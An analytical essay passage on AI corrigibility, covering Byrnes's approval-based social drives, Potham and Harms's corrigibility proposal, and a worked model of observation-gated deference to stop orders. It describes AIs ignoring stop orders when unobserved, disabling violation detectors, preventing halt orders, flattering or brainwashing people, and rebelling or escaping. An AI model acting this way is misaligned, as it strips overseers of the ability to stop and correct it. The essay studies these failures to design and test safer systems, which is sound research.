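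Bob then begins to feel some of the same pleasure when he only imagines Zoe's reaction. Eventually he can feel proud of something nobody will ever see. Byrnes thinks pride and self-image develop this way, and that much of human honesty and helpfulness comes from them.

For an AI, he would keep the two rewards for friends and leave out the two for enemies, by fixing the system to treat everyone as a friend. Sympathy reward alone would be dangerous, because an extremely capable AI that wanted only to maximise human pleasure might strap everybody to a table and connect them to a heroin drip. Approval reward should counteract this, since people would hate the plan and the AI would want to be something they could approve of.

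To build it, programmers would need to locate and label the AI's internal concepts of human emotions, the AI would have to use those concepts when dealing with people, and those thoughts would have to trigger the reward. Byrnes suggests having the AI watch many videos of people and then talk with live humans who react to its work. The programmers could use software that recognises particular people to choose whose approval counted, whereas parents can't choose whom their teenagers admire.

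The human circuit is still a hypothesis. Byrnes based it partly on neuroscience and partly on what a learning algorithm would need. He admits that nobody has the detailed model of human emotions that would help with the first step.

*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* offers a simpler explanation of human niceness. People constantly simulate what those around them want and often enjoy satisfying those wants, even a stranger's. An AI has to simulate people well to follow instructions, so progress in capabilities might also produce much of this motive. But being able to predict someone's wishes does not supply a reason to fulfil them, since a swindler also has to know what people want and uses that knowledge to rob them.

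### Whether norms need a chance of being caught

Byrnes was unsure whether motives based on approval would last in an AI far more powerful than people. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents the argument as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. It discusses his own honesty as an example and also covers how such motives work in general.

The pessimist argues that people follow norms because they want others to admire them in the future. A superintelligence with that motive could get far more admiration by brainwashing people and then altering their brains so they could adore it more intensely. Approval keeps people cooperative only because they have comparable power and can catch and shame each other.

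The optimist replies that approval reward also produces desires that aren't about future results. For example, someone may behave well because of what Jesus or a cartoon character would think. Brainwashing a cartoon character would achieve nothing, so a motive of this kind gives an AI no reason to seize power.

The pessimist doubts that imaginary judges are enough in the long run. People start to behave in strange or harmful ways when they live in isolation or have unchecked power over others, which suggests that pride needs occasional contact with someone who might really object. The optimist hopes this need depends on an adjustable feature of the brain that programmers could set differently in an AI.

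The pessimist answers that an AI can go wrong whether or not it keeps learning from feedback. Suppose a program labels the AI's actions as honest or dishonest, and the labels shape what the AI wants. If the AI keeps learning from the labels, it will eventually meet situations, perhaps involving new technology, in which the labels are wrong, and it will learn the wrong thing. If it stops learning from them, its picture of the world will keep changing until its old reactions no longer mean what they used to. Byrnes thinks designers probably have to accept the first risk, as human societies already do.

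Another worry is that one motive will slowly override the other. An AI that wanted maximum pleasure but also respected social norms might gradually shift the norms until people accepted the heroin drips. AI safety researchers call a related problem the nearest unblocked strategy, in which an agent that can't take its preferred route takes the closest one still open. The optimist thinks an AI with foresight would notice the gradual shift and object to it, just as it would object to changing the norms all at once.

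There may be no safe strength for a sympathy reward, because sympathy might start to overwhelm the other motives before it was strong enough to be useful. The optimist also argues that a safe balance must exist, since a very strong reward overwhelms everything else and a very weak one does nothing, but these extremes don't guarantee that any setting between them works. In the model by Soares and colleagues, the safe range for a shutdown reward similarly narrowed to a single value as manipulation became easier.

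Byrnes cautiously sides with the optimist, but he is more confident that a ruthless AI afraid of being caught would wait until it had a very good plan. This is consistent with the animal evidence, since a subordinate chimpanzee that fears a rival still takes food the rival can't see.

### A disagreeable adviser instead of an assistant

Byrnes doesn't recommend using these drives to make an AI corrigible. He would rather have an AI that loves working out what is true and tells people, even when they don't want to hear it.

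Byrnes begins his reasoning with how people come to take pride in something. Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur because people he admires care about wine, which Byrnes calls the person-first route. Bob could also take the desire-first route, where he loves the taste, comes to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then takes pride in being like them.

An AI trained by the person-first route will probably learn to please its supervisor rather than to be honest. If a supervisor called Hugh approves of 100 of its answers, 90 honest and 10 flattering mistakes, the rule "be honest" fits 90 of the approvals, while "please Hugh" fits all 100. By the desire-first route, an AI that innately disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding might come to take pride in honesty and clarity. Byrnes thinks something like this happened to him, but he is unsure of the mechanism.

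He rejects the kind of corrigibility associated with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which an AI helps people with whatever they are already trying to do. If immediate approval motivates the AI, it will flatter people. If eventual approval motivates it, it has a reason to brainwash them. If it takes pride in being helpful, it will still tend to flatter, because few people think someone who keeps pressing a disagreement is being helpful.

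He has a strategic reason too. He assumes a future in which one group has built brain-like AGI, others will do so within months or a couple of years, and attempts to stop them have failed. Most people with a helpful assistant would use it for their ordinary projects, not to protect the world from someone else's dangerous AI. A truth-seeking AI would study that problem and explain the options.

Byrnes dislikes this plan and expects it to fail, but he thinks the others are worse. People might not believe the AI's warnings, or the AI might be so persuasive that its mistakes would be as dangerous as its lies. If it cared too much about the future, it might escape and act on its own conclusions.

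His argument counts against making human approval the AI's main motive, but it is much weaker against making an AI accept a stop order. An honest adviser would report its own errors, as corrigibility requires. But a love of truth gives it no reason to abandon an inquiry when told to, so it might announce that it was going to finish.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Ram Potham and Max Harms propose an AI whose only goal is to keep a designated person, the principal, able to understand, guide and correct it. An AI with any second goal has a reason to resist changes that would threaten that goal. An AI with only the first goal has a reason to protect itself as the principal's tool, but loses that reason when the principal orders it to shut down.

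Their training examples show how this differs from both obedience and kindness. If the agent finds a refrigerator door open, it should close it, because the principal couldn't undo the mistake if the food spoiled. It should then tell the principal, in case the door was open for a reason. If the principal orders it to throw away all the food in the pantry, it should not give the unexpired tins to a food bank. Donating them might be kinder, but the agent would be pursuing an aim the principal hadn't given it.

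In a more disturbing example, the principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the agent refuses and offers accurate history. Potham and Harms classify the refusal as a failure of corrigibility. Their agent would therefore not be free to object, as Claude is under Anthropic's constitution, and its behaviour would depend heavily on who its principal was. They propose certifying principals, holding them legally responsible and adding technical limits on some harmful actions. Such limits would protect other people but would be an exception to the agent's single goal.

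Potham and Harms hope that corrigibility will reinforce itself. A nearly corrigible agent should want its principal to find and repair its remaining flaws, so it might become more corrigible over time. Byrnes considers this wishful thinking and doesn't see how it would apply to brain-like AGI. The idea seems most plausible for small flaws that the agent can recognise. An agent that had learned to want its principal to feel in control, for example, might see nothing to repair.

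The paper is a research plan and reports no results. It proposes training models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters and checking whether corrigibility persists in the larger ones. Other tests would look for an AI that only pretends to comply, create situations in which defection seems advantageous, and give the AI conflicting instructions from several people. These tests would provide better evidence than the argument about self-reinforcement.

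### A penalty for ignoring a stop order

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows why the gate on a deference drive matters so much. A supervisor tells an AI to stop in the middle of a task. Ignoring the order would gain the AI 10 points, but its deference drive imposes a penalty of 30. Stopping is worth 0.

Without a gate, ignoring the order is worth 10 − 30 = −20, so the AI stops. If the drive resembles a fear of being caught, the penalty is multiplied by q, the chance that someone is observing. Ignoring the order is then worth 10 − 30q, which is positive whenever q is below one third.

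| Drive | Gain from ignoring | Expected penalty | Result | The AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated | 10 | 30 | −20 | Stops |
| Gated, q = 1 | 10 | 30 | −20 | Stops |
| Gated, q = 0.5 | 10 | 15 | −5 | Stops |
| Gated, q = 0.1 | 10 | 3 | +7 | Continues |
| Ungated | 40 | 30 | +10 | Continues |

The first two rows are identical, so a test under open observation can't distinguish a gated drive from an ungated one. A larger penalty helps only to a limited extent, since it has to exceed 100 at q = 0.1 and 10,000 at q = 0.001.

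Two gates together can weaken the drive too much to stop the AI, even when either alone would not. Suppose the drive depends both on the AI being observed and on its supervisors being strong enough to enforce the order. If the chance of the first is 0.6 and the chance of the second is 0.5, the expected penalty is 30 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 9, and the AI continues. With only the first gate the expected penalty would be 18, and with only the second it would be 15, either of which is enough to stop the AI.

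The last row shows that once the gain exceeds 30, even an ungated penalty is too small, just as a starving animal will fight a rival it would normally avoid. Designers could cap the AI's gain from any task at, say, 20, or give stop orders absolute priority so that the AI doesn't weigh them against the task.

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested making AIs averse to risk, a related remedy that the philosophers William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley have developed. Such an AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world. Byrnes replied with an example in which the AI has to help prevent a catastrophe that would destroy it too. If rebelling has a 50% chance of preventing the catastrophe, and honest advice has a smaller chance because people may ignore it, even a cautious AI should rebel. A risk-averse AI defers only while the odds favour deferring, much as an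 animal yields to a rival that is likely to win.

### What to build and what to test

The calculation suggests that an AI's deference should not depend on its being observed or being weaker than its supervisor, since both conditions are likely to stop holding as the AI becomes more capable. Deference should still depend on the supervisor's identity, or the AI would obey anyone, but that identity needs better proof than a grey coat or a line in a prompt.

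An AI need not check authority equally strictly for every order. Anyone can press the emergency button on an escalator, but only staff with a key can restart it. Similarly, an AI could accept a halt from many people and demand strong proof of authority before resuming work or taking on a new task. Pranksters could then interrupt it, which is usually a smaller problem than having no way to stop it.

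The drive should cover orders to stop and leave the AI free to refuse other orders, as guide dogs may. Stopping usually gives people time to think. When stopping halfway is dangerous, as in a database transfer, designers could have the AI prepare a safe stopping procedure in advance. They shouldn't let it decide during the task that stopping is too dangerous, because an AI that wanted to continue could always claim that.

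Soares and colleagues showed that a large enough reward for accepting halts would lead the AI to provoke halts. A penalty for ignoring halts avoids this, because an AI that stops gets nothing extra. But the penalty applies only after someone orders a halt, so the AI may try to prevent the order.

In the earlier shutdown example, an AI that gained nothing from stopping did better by misleading its programmers than by working honestly. The drive must therefore also penalise concealment and interference with the stop command.

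Tests should focus on the conditions in which a gated drive would fail. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that safe motives need not resemble human ones if they produce safe behaviour whenever the AI actually has an opportunity to go rogue. By that standard, even many obedient answers in supervised chats are weak evidence that an AI is safe.

A useful experiment would test whether an AI obeys an order to stop when it has a strong reason to continue. Milgram's participants never had such a reason when they were told to stop. Researchers could separately vary how much the AI would gain by continuing, how likely it seemed that someone was observing it, and how powerful its supervisor appeared. If the AI stopped less often when observation seemed less likely, its deference would depend on being observed in a way that nobody intended. Researchers should also repeat the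 test after letting the AI win a series of arguments with its supervisors, since mice stop yielding after a series of arranged wins. In another version, someone other than the usual supervisor would take the controls and order the AI to continue.

An AI that obeys every one of 300 independent stop orders could still have a failure rate of about 1%, by the usual statistical bound. That bound applies only to situations like those tested. Researchers can't safely give an AI real power over them, so they have to simulate that power, and an AI that recognises the simulation will assume that somebody is watching.

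### When learned values depart from the penalty

All these calculations assume that the number in the program is the AI's goal. In a learning system, the penalty is only a signal that shapes the goals the AI develops, and those goals may not match the penalty.

Suppose programmers write a penalty of 30 that applies whenever the AI ignores a stop order, with no gate, and train the AI with 1,000 stop orders in a monitored laboratory. The AI might learn that ignoring a stop order is always bad, or that it is bad only when the monitors are on. Both lessons fit all 1,000 cases, so the AI could learn a gate that isn't in the code.

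More monitoring reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. A program can impose the penalty only when it detects that the AI has ignored an order, so in practice even an ungated penalty depends on detection. If the program catches 90% of violations, the average penalty is 27, which is still enough. An AI that learned to disable the detector could bring the average close to zero.

LeCun's 2022 design also faces this difficulty, because its intrinsic cost is fixed but its critic is learned. To evaluate a plan with effects far in the future, the AI relies on the critic's estimate. If the critic was never trained on a stop order that the AI could safely ignore, its estimate for that case is a guess, however carefully the designers wrote the intrinsic cost.

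Designers can also make use of the gap between signal and value. An AI might come to dislike ignoring stop orders so strongly that it obeyed them even when it knew it would not be penalised for ignoring them, much as a person with a phobia of spiders avoids a harmless one. Programmers might try to preserve this reaction by halting updates to it at the right moment. Byrnes thinks that halting updates tends to produce phobias and risk aversion rather than niceness. A phobia of ignoring stop orders might almost be enough, but people with phobias also arrange their lives to avoid what they fear, and an AI could do the same by making sure that nobody was able to tell it to stop.
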